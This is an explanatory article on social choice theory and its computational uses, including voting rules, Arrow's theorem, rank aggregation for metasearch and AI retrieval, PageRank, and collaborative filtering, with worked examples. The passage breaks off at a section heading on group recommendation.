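# AI systems as voters and vote counters in collective decisions

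## Voting rules and the jobs a computer can do in a vote

Social choice theory studies rules that turn the preferences or judgements of many into one collective decision. It covers elections, the best-known case, but also a committee hiring one applicant or a town dividing a budget. The field began in eighteenth-century France, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how to pick a winner from more than two candidates. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it a mathematical footing with his doctoral thesis. According to Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss (2012) in *Computational Social Choice*, computer scientists made their first clear contributions around 1990, in a handful of papers on how much calculation certain voting rules require. Programs have since applied such rules to search results and product recommendations, and since 2023 researchers have also had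 language models, the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots, cast votes.

### Ballots and rules

A ballot is what a voter submits, which can be one name, a set of names, a grade for each candidate, or a ranking from best to worst. A voting rule is a procedure that turns everyone's ballots into a winner, a set of tied winners, or a ranking of all the options. The aggregator is whoever or whatever applies the rule, such as a returning officer or a program.

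Suppose nine voters have to choose among three options, A, B and C, and rank them like this:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 3 | B > C > A |
| 2 | C > B > A |

Under plurality rule, also called first past the post, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. A gets four votes, B three and C two, so A wins. Five of the nine voters consider A the worst option, but they can't express that on a plurality ballot.

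The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With n options, a first place earns n − 1 points, a second place n − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. Here the places are worth 2, 1 and 0. A gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, C gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and B wins with 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12.

Condorcet's method compares the options two at a time. Five voters prefer B to A and four prefer A to B; seven prefer B to C and two prefer C to B. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. A, which won under plurality, loses to both B and C by five votes to four.

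The Kemeny ranking extends pairwise comparison from choosing a winner to ranking all the options. It is the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise opinions. With nine voters and three pairs, there are 27 such opinions. B > C > A contradicts ten of them: two on B against C, four on B against A and four on C against A. B > A > C contradicts eleven and A > B > C twelve, and the other three possible rankings do worse, so B > C > A is the Kemeny ranking. Six rankings are easy to check by hand, but ten options have more than 3.6 million. Brandt and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even with four voters, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

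In approval voting, voters mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The table above does not determine the winner, because a ranking does not show which options a voter finds acceptable. If all nine voters mark only their favourite, A wins. If the two C voters also mark B, B wins with five marks. If instead the three B voters also mark C, C wins with five. Theorists disagree about whether this flexibility is a merit or a defect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

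B looks like the sensible choice in this example because Borda, Condorcet and Kemeny all point to it, but that agreement is partly luck. In a similar case from Brandt and colleagues, four Dutchmen, three Germans and two Frenchmen choose a drink for lunch. Milk wins under plurality, wine is the Condorcet winner, and beer wins if the group repeatedly eliminates the drink with the fewest first places. Borda and Condorcet also disagree in a 21-voter election from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voting methods, where one candidate wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38 but loses the head-to-head vote against the runner-up by 10 to 11. Serious theorists still disagree about whether to follow Borda or Condorcet in such cases.

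### Arrow's theorem

Head-to-head majorities can also form a cycle, which is a worse problem than disagreeing with Borda. If three voters have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No option beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the group decides by a series of head-to-head votes, the order of the votes determines the winner. C wins if A meets B first and the winner of that vote meets C. A wins if the first vote is B against C, and B wins if it is A against C. A chairperson who sets the order can therefore choose the winner without changing any ballots.

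Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Arrow's contribution was to stop examining voting rules one by one and to ask which procedures could meet a list of requirements. His procedures take a ranking (ties allowed) from each of a finite number of people and derive a collective preference. In the modern form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the requirements are these:

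- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every person strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
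- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where anyone places a further option z.

Arrow proved that with two or more people and three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

Each of the rules above fails at least one requirement. Pairwise majority voting respects unanimity and compares only two options at a time, but it can produce a cycle. Plurality and Borda always produce a ranking but violate independence. In the nine-voter example, plurality places A above B by four votes to three. If the two C voters move B to the top of their ballots, plurality places B above A by five to four, even though nobody has changed their mind about A versus B. Borda can even reverse the order of three options. The encyclopedia's entry on voting methods gives an election with seven voters in which A, B and C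 score 15, 14 and 13 points and everyone ranks a fourth candidate, X, last. When four of the voters move X up a place or two without changing their order of A, B and C, the scores become 11, 12 and 13, which reverses the collective order of the three. Kemeny's rule satisfies only a weaker form of independence, which applies to options next to each other in the final ranking.

The impossibility mostly remains even if the group only has to choose a winner instead of ranking all the options. Brandt and colleagues present a version of the theorem that replaces the ranking requirement with one for consistency between choices. If a list of options is shortened and some of the options chosen from the original list remain, the group must choose exactly those. No voting rule can meet this requirement together with the theorem's other conditions.

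Relaxing the unrestricted domain is more promising. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line, as tax rates can, so that every voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is then always the Condorcet winner. The nine-voter example fits this pattern when the options are ordered A, B, C. Four voters favour A, three favour B and two favour C, so the median voter, the fifth, favours B. The three-voter cycle is not single-peaked in any order, because each option is some voter's last choice, and under single-peaked preferences the middle of three options is never anyone's last choice. How much this helps in practice depends on the subject of the vote. A group can't control whether its members' preferences are single-peaked, and political opinions often vary along more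 than one dimension.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem takes people's preferences as given, but voters may have reasons to misreport them. Under plurality, the two C voters in the example end up with A, the option they like least. If both vote for B instead, B wins by five votes to four and they get their second choice. Casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences to get a better result is called strategic voting.

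Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that the trouble is not limited to plurality. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states the result exactly, for any rule that takes rankings as ballots, leaves nothing to chance and always selects a single option. Every such rule has at least one of three defects: it is manipulable, it is dictatorial, or it can never produce more than two different outcomes. A rule is manipulable if, in at least one possible situation, a single voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. It is dictatorial if one particular person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.

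The definition concerns a single voter, but the two C voters acted together. If only one of them switches to B, A and B tie at four votes each. If the tie-break favours B, that voter has changed the result alone. If it favours A, the remaining C voter can now do so by switching to B. A single voter can also manipulate a Borda count. In a five-voter example from the encyclopedia's entry on voting methods, C leads A by ten points to nine. If a voter who sincerely ranks A first and C second ranks C last instead, C falls to eight points and A wins.

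The theorem guarantees that opportunities to gain by voting insincerely exist, but it does not establish how often they arise or how much calculation a voter would need to find one. Its conditions matter as much as those of Arrow's theorem. When preferences are single-peaked, for example, no voter can gain by lying under the rule that elects the median voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite is to the right of the winner gains nothing by claiming a position even further right, because the median stays the same, and falsely claiming a position on the left can only move the winner further away.

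Using chance is another way to prevent manipulation, though not an attractive one. If the group draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, nobody has a reason to lie. The same holds if it draws two options at random and takes a majority vote between them. Gibbard's 1977 result is that, where voters rank the options without ties, every rule that is safe from manipulation amounts to a lottery over rules in which either a single voter has all the influence or only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must also never elect an option that everyone ranks below some other option, the rule must choose a dictator by lottery.

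### Reconciling wants and estimating facts

So far the voters have wanted different things, but people also vote to find something out. In *From AI to Computational Social Choice* (2022), the computer scientist Jérôme Lang lists twelve everyday collective decisions and divides them along this line. In nine of them, such as choosing a film for the evening or deciding which public projects to fund, people combine preferences, and no correct answer exists apart from what they want. The other three are a jury agreeing on a verdict, a crowd of people labelling pictures, and several search engines ranking the same web pages. Here the voters offer judgements about a truth that does not depend on the vote, although Lang grants that the relevance of a web page is less objective than where someone took a photograph.

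A group that reconciles wants has no correct answer to check against, so it can judge a voting rule only by how the rule treats people and options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to support (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). Responding positively means that votes moving towards an option never hurt it, and that they break a tie in its favour. A group that estimates a fact can instead judge a rule by how often it gets the fact right. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that majority rule does well here too, at least when the voters are better than a coin toss and make their mistakes independently.

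With two options, the two tests can thus lead to the same rule, but they can also lead to different ones. Arrow's nondictatorship condition forbids giving one person all the influence, and the objection to doing so is obvious when the aim is to reconcile what people want. But if a group must decide whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and one member reads X-rays far better than the rest, following her alone may well produce the most correct answers. Equal treatment of voters is a demand of fairness, and Brandt and colleagues remark that fairness is not a goal in itself when a program merges search results.

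The same rule can be used to find a compromise or to estimate a correct answer, with a different justification for each. Kemeny's rule is a reasonable compromise between conflicting wants because it overrides as few pairwise preferences as possible. It is also a statistical estimate. If a correct ranking exists and every ballot is a noisy copy of it, the Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be correct, under a particular assumption about how the noise arises. Many real votes mix the two purposes. For example, a town voting on a flood barrier has to judge whether the barrier will hold, which is a question of fact, and decide what it should give up to pay for it, which depends on what residents want.

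### Five jobs for a computer

In a vote, a computer can advise a voter, cast its own vote, act as a particular person's delegate, aggregate the ballots, or write the options. The nine-voter example is small enough to show how each job can affect the result.

When an AI system acts as an adviser, people still fill in their own ballots. For example, a resident might ask a chatbot which of three park proposals would suit someone with small children, then vote after reading the answer. The voting rule doesn't change, but a chatbot that advises many voters can shift many ballots in the same direction. Under plurality, persuading only two C voters to switch to B is enough to make B win instead of A.

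A program votes on its own behalf when its ballot represents no one else. For example, three image-recognition programs might each label the same photograph, with the majority label being recorded. Brandt and colleagues also describe societies of autonomous software agents, each with its own objectives and information, that need a rule for making joint decisions. The photograph has a correct label, so the vote can be judged by its accuracy. Agents with conflicting objectives face the older problem of reconciling what they want, and the two theorems do not require voters to be human.

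An AI delegate predicts, recommends or casts one particular person's vote, or argues on that person's behalf. For example, a calendar program might use its owner's habits to tick the acceptable slots in a meeting poll. A delegate that only recommends a vote is close to an adviser, but it is judged by a narrower standard, which is whether the ballot matches what the person wants. Early work on computational social choice often mentioned algorithms acting for individuals. Lang wrote in 2022 that researchers had more or less abandoned the idea, but they have since returned to it because of language models.

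Of the five jobs, computers have done the aggregator's the longest. A metasearch engine sends one query to several search engines, treats each list of results as a ballot and combines them into a single ranking. The search engines are then the voters, so computers can fill two roles in one decision. The aggregator's power lies in the choice of rule, since the same ballots elect A under plurality and B under Borda. It also matters whether anyone can check the result. A plurality count needs only addition. Lang points out that Kemeny's rule probably has no short proof that would let voters verify the winner themselves; a full justification in the next day's newspaper could run to thousands of pages.

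Whoever writes the options acts before anyone votes. A program might read several hundred comments from residents about an empty building and draft three proposals for them to choose from. Arrow's framework offers little help in judging this work because it starts from a fixed list of options. But the list can change the winner. With A, B and C on the ballot, plurality elects A. If C is left out, B wins by five votes to four, and if B is left out, C wins by the same margin.

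## Combining rankings in web search

In metasearch, the search engines are the voters and the web pages are the candidates. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) applies social choice theory to this kind of vote. At least 24 general-purpose search engines existed in February 2001, and none covered the whole web. Some had begun to sell places in their results, and many authors of web pages had learned to manipulate the ranking formulas. Dwork and colleagues hoped that combining several engines' rankings would protect users from the faults of any single engine.

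In metasearch, a handful of engines vote on hundreds of pages, whereas political elections usually have many voters and few candidates. The ballots are also incomplete. An engine shows only its top few hundred results, and if a page is missing, the engine may have ranked it lower or never indexed it.

### A spam page in three lists

Suppose three engines return the same four pages. A, B and C are useful, while S is a spam page whose author has fooled Engine 1.

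| Page | Place in Engine 1 | Place in Engine 2 | Place in Engine 3 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The Borda count produces the order A, B, S, C. Engines 2 and 3 both rank S last, but S still finishes above C because it gets 3 points from Engine 1, while C gets only 1 point each from Engines 2 and 3.

Head-to-head majorities give a different result. A, B and C each beat S by two engines to one. A beats B by two to one, and all three engines rank both A and B above C. The majorities therefore form the order A, B, C, S, without a cycle.

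Dwork and colleagues base their defence against spam on the extended Condorcet criterion. If the pages can be split into two groups so that a majority prefers every page in the upper group to every page in the lower one, the final ranking must keep the whole upper group above the whole lower group. The Borda count doesn't satisfy this criterion. In the example, S can form a lower group by itself, so any rule that satisfies the criterion puts S last.

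How well this works against real spam depends on whether, for any two pages, the majority of engines agrees with the majority of human evaluators, as Dwork and colleagues assume. They define spam as a page that an engine ranks higher than a typical user would. With three engines, a trick that works on only one of them fails, but no method of merging the lists can correct for a trick that works on two. The same trick is presumably more likely to work on engines with similar ranking formulas.

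### Kendall tau distance and the cost of exact answers

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. The ranking A, B, C, S differs from Engine 1's list on three pairs, because Engine 1 puts S above the other three pages. It matches Engine 2's list exactly and differs from Engine 3's on one pair, A and B, for a total distance of four. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the smallest total. No ranking has a total below four here, because A, B, C, S agrees with the majority of engines on every pair. Borda's order has a total of five.

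This was easy because the majorities did not form a cycle. When they do, any ranking has to overrule some of them, and it is hard to choose which ones so that the result disagrees as little as possible with the original lists. Dwork and colleagues relate this to the well-known problem of finding the smallest number of arrows to delete from a network so that no cycle remains. They show how to turn any such network into four rankings whose Kemeny ranking gives the answer. A fast method for finding the Kemeny ranking of four lists would therefore solve the network problem, which is NP-hard.

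With two lists the task is trivial, since either list is a Kemeny ranking. The case of three lists stayed open for 25 years, until July 2026, when *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* proved that it is hard too. The first paper explains that the older proof does not carry over because it relies on even majority margins, which only an even number of voters can produce. The second shows that the problem stays hard even if every pair of candidates splits the voters two to one.

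These results concern the worst case. Bredereck computed exact Kemeny rankings for real data with up to 30 candidates in *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2009), and the number of votes hardly affected the running time. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms and found that the best choice depends on whether the rankings show a strong consensus, a weak one or none. But merging the top 100 results from several search engines can easily involve more than 400 pages, so Dwork and colleagues looked for faster methods.

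### The footrule approximation

One of their methods replaces Kendall tau with a distance that is easier to minimise, the Spearman footrule. For each page, it takes the difference between the page's positions in the two rankings, ignoring the sign, and then adds up these differences:

F(σ, τ) = Σ |σ(i) − τ(i)|

Here σ(i) and τ(i) are the positions of page i in the two rankings. Between the ranking A, B, C, S and Engine 1's list, S moves three places and the other pages move one place each, so the footrule distance, F, is 6. The Kendall tau distance, K, is 3. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that K ≤ F ≤ 2K for any two complete rankings, so the two distances are always within a factor of two of each other.

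The footrule is easier to minimise because the amount each page adds to the total depends only on that page's own position. Putting S fourth adds 3, because Engine 1 ranks it three places higher and Engines 2 and 3 also rank it fourth. Putting S third adds 4. A program can calculate this amount for every page in every position, then give each page a position so that the total is as low as possible. This is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs, and *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (Alimi, Mehrabiun and Zarei, 2025) reports a running time that grows as n^2.5 for n pages. In the example, the lowest possible total is 8. Two rankings achieve it, and both put S last: A, B, C, S and B, A, C, S. Borda's order has a total of 10.

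For complete lists, the best footrule ranking has at most twice the total Kendall distance of the Kemeny ranking. This follows because the footrule distance between two rankings is at least their Kendall distance and at most twice it, and no ranking has a smaller footrule total than the best footrule ranking.

However, a factor of two is a weak guarantee. Alimi and colleagues note that picking one of the input lists at random achieves the same factor on average. In the example, this would put the spam page first one time in three. A merged ranking can thus be fairly close to the ballots overall and still have spam at the top, so closeness alone does not ensure that a ranking meets the extended Condorcet criterion.

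Minimising the footrule is also NP-hard when the lists are incomplete. Dwork and colleagues instead use a scaled footrule, which divides each position by the length of its list before comparing. The quick assignment method then works again, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### MC4 and local Kemenization

Dwork and colleagues also propose four methods based on Markov chains, which are random processes where the next step depends only on the current position. The most successful one, MC4, works like this:

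1. Start at any page, P.
2. Pick a page, Q, at random from all the pages that appear on any list.
3. If a majority of the engines that list both pages rank Q above P, move to Q. Otherwise stay at P.
4. Keep repeating steps 2 and 3 from the current page, and rank the pages by the share of time the process spends at each in the long run.

In the spam example, the process can move from S to any other page, from C to A or B, and from B only to A. It can never leave A, so A comes first. The program then removes A and starts again, which puts B second, C third and S last. When several pages beat one another in a cycle, the process keeps moving among them, and the time it spends at each page determines their order. MC4 can also rank pages that no engine lists together, because the process can move between them through other pages.

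MC4 can still violate the extended Condorcet criterion, so Dwork and colleagues add a final step, local Kemenization. It takes a ranking from any method and adds the pages to a new list one at a time, starting with the top page. Each page enters at the bottom and moves up as long as a majority prefers it to the page directly above.

Borda's order is A, B, S, C, so A goes in first. B enters below A and stays there, because a majority of the engines rank A above B. S enters below B and also stays. C enters below S but moves up one place, because two of the three engines rank C above S. It stops there because all the engines rank B above C. The result is A, B, C, S.

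Local Kemenization swaps two neighbouring pages only if a majority supports the change, and the result always satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion. The result can still be far from the Kemeny ranking. Suppose one engine lists only X and Y, in that order, another lists only Y and then Z, and a hundred others list only Z and then X. In the order X, Y, Z, the only engine that lists both pages of a neighbouring pair agrees with their order, so swapping neighbours never helps. But the order Z, X, Y would contradict only one engine instead of a hundred.

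In *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) study another method that is quick to compute. It ranks the Borda winner first, removes it from every ballot, and repeats the process for each later place. In the spam example, this ranks A first and B second, and C then beats S by two engines to one. In simulations, the resulting rankings were typically closer to Kemeny's than those from a single Borda count. But the method does not always rank a Condorcet winner first.

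### The test with seven search engines

Dwork and colleagues tested their methods on 38 queries, such as "cheese" and "lyme disease", using the top 100 results from AltaVista, Alltheweb, Excite, Google, HotBot, Lycos and Northern Light. The table shows the average distance between the merged lists and the engines' own lists. On each scale, lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Method | Kendall tau | Kendall tau after local Kemenization | Scaled footrule |
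|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.440 |
| Scaled footrule | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.137 |
| MC3, a Markov chain version of Borda | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| MC4 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.181 |

MC4's Kendall distance was about half of Borda's. Dwork and colleagues conclude that MC4 outperformed all the other methods, but the scaled footrule method did better on scaled footrule distance, as one would expect. Local Kemenization usually changed the distances by only 1 to 3 per cent. All these distances measure how closely the merged lists agree with the search engines' rankings. Dwork and colleagues did not have users judge whether the merged lists were more useful.

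The engines' lists also overlapped very little. Of about 423 different pages per query, 284.5 on average appeared in only one engine's top 100, and fewer than two appeared in all seven. If only one engine lists a page, that engine's ranking alone determines every comparison involving the page, so majority voting offers no protection if the page is spam.

In a separate spam test, Dwork and colleagues chose nine pages that they considered spam and had fooled at least two engines. One page that an engine had ranked first fell to 77th with the scaled footrule and 93rd with MC4, both followed by local Kemenization. Another, which three engines had ranked 6th, 16th and 18th, fell to 66th with MC4 but only to 23rd with the scaled footrule. Dwork and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

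### PageRank and link farms

One of the seven engines, Google, already used a vote of another kind to produce its own list. Its PageRank algorithm treats web pages as both voters and candidates, and each link as a vote for the page it points to. Votes from high-scoring pages count for more, and each page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. The score of a page p is

PR(p) = Σ PR(q) / L(q)

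where the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The score also equals the share of time that someone would spend on p in the long run if they kept following links at random. For this to work, every page must be reachable from every other. The real web doesn't meet that condition, so practical versions add occasional jumps to a random page.

Suppose X links to Y and Z, Y links to Z, and Z links to X. If the scores add up to 1, X and Z get 0.4 each and Y gets 0.2. X and Y each have one incoming link, but X receives all of Z's influence and Y receives half of X's.

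Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, asked which principles lead to this formula. They found five:

- Isomorphism: the names of the pages make no difference.
- Self edge: a page that adds a link to itself rises above any page it was level with, stays above those it already beat, and leaves the order of the other pages unchanged.
- Vote by committee: if a page links to several new pages instead, and each of these links to everything the original page used to link to, the order of the existing pages stays the same.
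- Collapsing: if two pages link to the same pages but not to each other, and no page links to both of them, merging them does not change the order of the rest.
- Proxy: if several equally ranked pages link only to one page, and that page links to the same number of others, removing it and connecting the two sets one to one does not change the order of the rest.

Altman and Tennenholtz proved that, if every page is reachable from every other, a ranking system satisfies all five requirements if and only if it always orders pages as PageRank does. They started with an existing procedure and found a set of requirements that only it can meet, whereas Arrow started with attractive requirements and showed that no procedure could meet them all. Anyone who accepts PageRank is therefore committed to the five requirements, but the theorem can't establish that those commitments are wise.

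The self-edge axiom is the most doubtful, since it lets a page vote for itself. In the example, if Y adds a link to itself, half of its influence flows back and all three pages end up with the same score. Banning such links would not solve the problem because, as Altman and Tennenholtz note, a page can get the same effect by exchanging links with a new page that links nowhere else.

A link farm does this on a larger scale, using a group of pages that exist mainly to raise another page's score. Suppose Y's owner creates nine new pages that link only to Y, and Y links to all nine as well as to Z. Nine tenths of Y's influence now returns to Y. Under the formula, Y's score becomes five times that of X or Z, although no other owner has changed a link. The random jumps in practical versions limit how long influence circulates in such a loop, but they also give each new page a little influence to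 pass on.

Under the vote-by-committee axiom, Y could not help Z by sending its vote through ten new pages, because they would only divide the influence that Y already had. But the farm works because its links lead back to Y. Anyone who wants to prevent this has to reject the self-edge axiom, which, by the theorem, means giving up the pure PageRank ordering.

### Reciprocal rank fusion in AI assistants

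Merging ranked lists has become useful again for AI assistants that look up documents before they answer. Many of them use a formula from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. Reciprocal rank fusion, or RRF, gives each document d the score

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

with one term for each list. A first place is worth 1/61 and a second place 1/62. The constant 60 limits how much a single high placement can achieve. Cormack and colleagues chose it in a pilot experiment and found that the exact value mattered little.

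They tested RRF on document collections with relevance judgements, so their results are better evidence of usefulness than a comparison of distances. Their main measure, mean average precision, rises when relevant documents appear nearer the top. On four sets of submissions to TREC, a series of search competitions, RRF beat a method based on pairwise majorities every time. It also beat CombMNZ, which combines the systems' own relevance scores, on three of the four. Across the pilot and TREC experiments, its average advantage over these methods and the best single system was 4 to 5 per cent. CombMNZ did slightly better on another dataset, LETOR 3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

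Cormack and colleagues suspect that RRF beats majority voting because one or two systems can lift a document that the others underrate. In the spam example, this same effect lifts the spam page above the real one again. S scores 1/61 + 1/64 + 1/64 = 0.04764, and C scores 1/64 + 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.04737. S would stay ahead of C if any other positive constant replaced 60.

The two approaches differ in how they treat a page that one engine ranks much higher than the others do. A majority rule loses useful information if the other engines have missed a good page, while RRF ranks the page too high if someone has manipulated the one engine's results. Cormack and colleagues did not test for resistance to spam, so their results do not settle which case is more common on the open web.

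AI assistants often use RRF to combine the results of two searches. A keyword search finds passages that contain the query's words, and a semantic search finds passages with a similar meaning, even if the words differ. In April 2026, Cloudflare's *AI Search now has hybrid search and relevance boosting* announced that its service could run both searches in parallel and merge the results with RRF or one other method. Cloudflare's *Hybrid search* documentation lists RRF as the default and recommends it for most uses. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide and Microsoft's *RankingOptions interface* both describe settings for how much weight RRF gives to each search.

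With only two lists, majorities offer no defence against spam. The two searches either agree on the order of two passages or tie at one vote each, and the extended Condorcet criterion can't break ties, so the formula and its weights determine the order of tied passages. Suppose an author has stuffed a passage with likely search terms, so that it comes first in the keyword search but 50th in the semantic search. With equal weights and the constant 60, it scores 1/61 + 1/110 = 0.0255 and ranks above a passage that comes 20th in both searches, which scores 2/80 = 0.0250. If the developer gives the semantic search twice the weight, the stuffed passage scores 0.0346 and ranks below the other, which scores 0.0375.

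Users of ordinary web search can scroll past a bad result, but an assistant's user usually reads an answer that the language model has written from the passages it received. According to OpenAI, its file search tool for assistants can split a complex question into several searches, runs keyword and semantic searches, and reranks the results before the model answers. By default, the model receives at most 20 passages, so a passage that ranks too low cannot influence the answer.

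## Collaborative filtering: recommending from other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering uses other people's ratings to give each user a different list, whereas metasearch gives everyone who enters the same query the same merged list. *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems* (Pennock, Horvitz and Giles, 2000) defines collaborative filtering as predicting one user's preferences from those of a group. If people who agreed with Ana about three films also liked a fourth, a film service can recommend the fourth film to her. Users of Tapestry, a system from 1992, had to find like-minded people themselves. GroupLens (1994) and Ringo (1995) were the first systems to make the predictions automatically.

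A system that predicts Ana's opinion of a film is estimating a fact, because she can watch the film and report whether the prediction was right. If the system has to choose one film for Ana and her friends, it must reconcile what different people want.

### Similar users and weighted averages

Suppose Ana has rated three films, and Ben and Carla have rated five, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 |
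|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

A neighbour-based system first measures how similar each person is to Ana. One simple way is to average the squared differences between their ratings and hers for films 1 to 3. This average, d, is 1/3 for Ben and 3 for Carla, so a weight of 1/(1 + d) is 0.75 for Ben and 0.25 for Carla. GroupLens instead used correlation, which can also produce negative weights, so that a film's predicted rating rises if people with tastes opposite to Ana's dislike it.

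The predicted rating is the weighted average of the other users' ratings:

P(j) = Σ w(i) R(i, j) / Σ w(i)

Here w(i) is the weight of user i, and R(i, j) is that user's rating of film j. Film 4 gets 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25 and film 5 gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5, so the system recommends film 4. An unweighted average would favour film 5 by 4 to 3.5.

### Matrix factorisation

Comparing users directly is difficult when they have rated few of the same films. One standard dataset, also used in *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 users for about 3,900 films, so about 96 per cent of the possible ratings are missing.

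Matrix factorisation fills in missing ratings by giving each user and each film a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. If Ana's vector is (1.5, 0.5) and a film's is (2, 2), the prediction is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. For a film with the vector (0.5, 3), it is 2.25.

The system learns these numbers from the known ratings. It usually starts with random vectors and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

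Σ (r(u, i) − p(u) · q(i))² + λ (Σ |p(u)|² + Σ |q(i)|²)

The first sum covers every known rating r(u, i), and p(u) and q(i) are the vectors of user u and film i. The second part penalises large numbers in the vectors, which helps keep the system from fitting accidental patterns, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With 20 numbers per vector, about 200,000 numbers would replace a table with more than 23 million cells.

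Nobody has to specify what the numbers mean. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) write that a number may correspond to a recognisable quality, such as a film's quirkiness, or to nothing that people can interpret. They report that matrix factorisation beat classic neighbour methods in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. Community Notes uses matrix factorisation to decide which notes to show under social media posts.

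### The Pennock-Horvitz-Giles result

A weighted average seems natural, but Pennock and colleagues asked what could justify it. They began with four conditions, three of which they adapted from Arrow's theorem:

- Universal domain: the system accepts any set of ratings and makes a prediction for every film that somebody has rated.
- Unanimity: if all the other users rate film 4 above film 5, the system predicts that Ana will too.
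- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the predicted order of two films that Ana hasn't rated may depend on the ratings for those two and for the films she has rated, but not on the ratings for any other film.
- Scale invariance: the recommended order stays the same if a user expresses the same preferences on a different scale.

Arrow didn't need the fourth condition because his voters submit rankings, which have no scale. Film critics, however, rate on different scales. Pennock and colleagues mention some who score films out of 100, out of five stars or out of four, and one who only gives a thumbs up or down.

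They argue that if Ana has more than two films left to rate, a system can meet all four conditions only by picking one other user and copying that user's order of the remaining films. The choice of user may depend on the ratings for films Ana has already rated, so the system can copy different users for different people. If the chosen user hasn't rated some of the remaining films, the system copies a second user's order for those.

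The prediction reduces to Arrow's problem if the ratings for films 1 to 3, which show how similar each user is to Ana, are held fixed. The system must then combine the other users' opinions of the remaining films into one order. Scale invariance prevents it from comparing the strength of Carla's preference for film 5 with that of Ben's for film 4, so it can use only the order in which each user ranks the films. Independence requires it to order each pair of films separately. By Arrow's theorem, it can then produce a consistent order of three or more films that respects unanimity only by following one person.

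GroupLens, Ringo and similar systems avoid the problem by giving up scale invariance. Suppose Carla switches to scoring films out of 20, so her ratings for films 4 and 5 become 8 and 20. If the weights stay the same, as they can when the system measures similarity by correlation, film 5 beats film 4 by 7.25 to 5.75. This happens because her larger numbers now outweigh Ben's, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

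Pennock and colleagues also consider a weaker condition. The order must stay the same if, for example, all users' ratings double or one user adds a point to all their ratings, but it may change if only one user's ratings double. They show that this condition and the other three together permit only weighted averages with no negative weights. Anyone who uses such an average therefore has to assume that a two-point difference means as much coming from Ben as from Carla.

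Other systems give up independence. A system can rescale each person's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, but a new rating for an unrelated film may then widen someone's range and reverse the order of films 4 and 5. Matrix factorisation has a similar effect because a new rating changes the vector of the user who gave it, which in turn changes the vectors of other films and users.

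The four conditions as worded leave a loophole. A system could rescale each person's ratings using their range on only the films Ana has rated, and base the weights on the rescaled ratings. A weighted average of the rescaled ratings would then satisfy all four conditions, as long as the other users did not give all those films the same score. The impossibility holds only if scale invariance meets the stronger requirement of applying to the unrated films on their own.

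Following one person is also less objectionable here than in an election, because Ben would control only Ana's recommendations, and she could ignore them. The aim is to predict Ana's opinion, so the better objection is that one person's ratings are sparse and unreliable. Pennock and colleagues themselves expect commercial designers to care more about accurate predictions than about such conditions.

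### Recommending to a group

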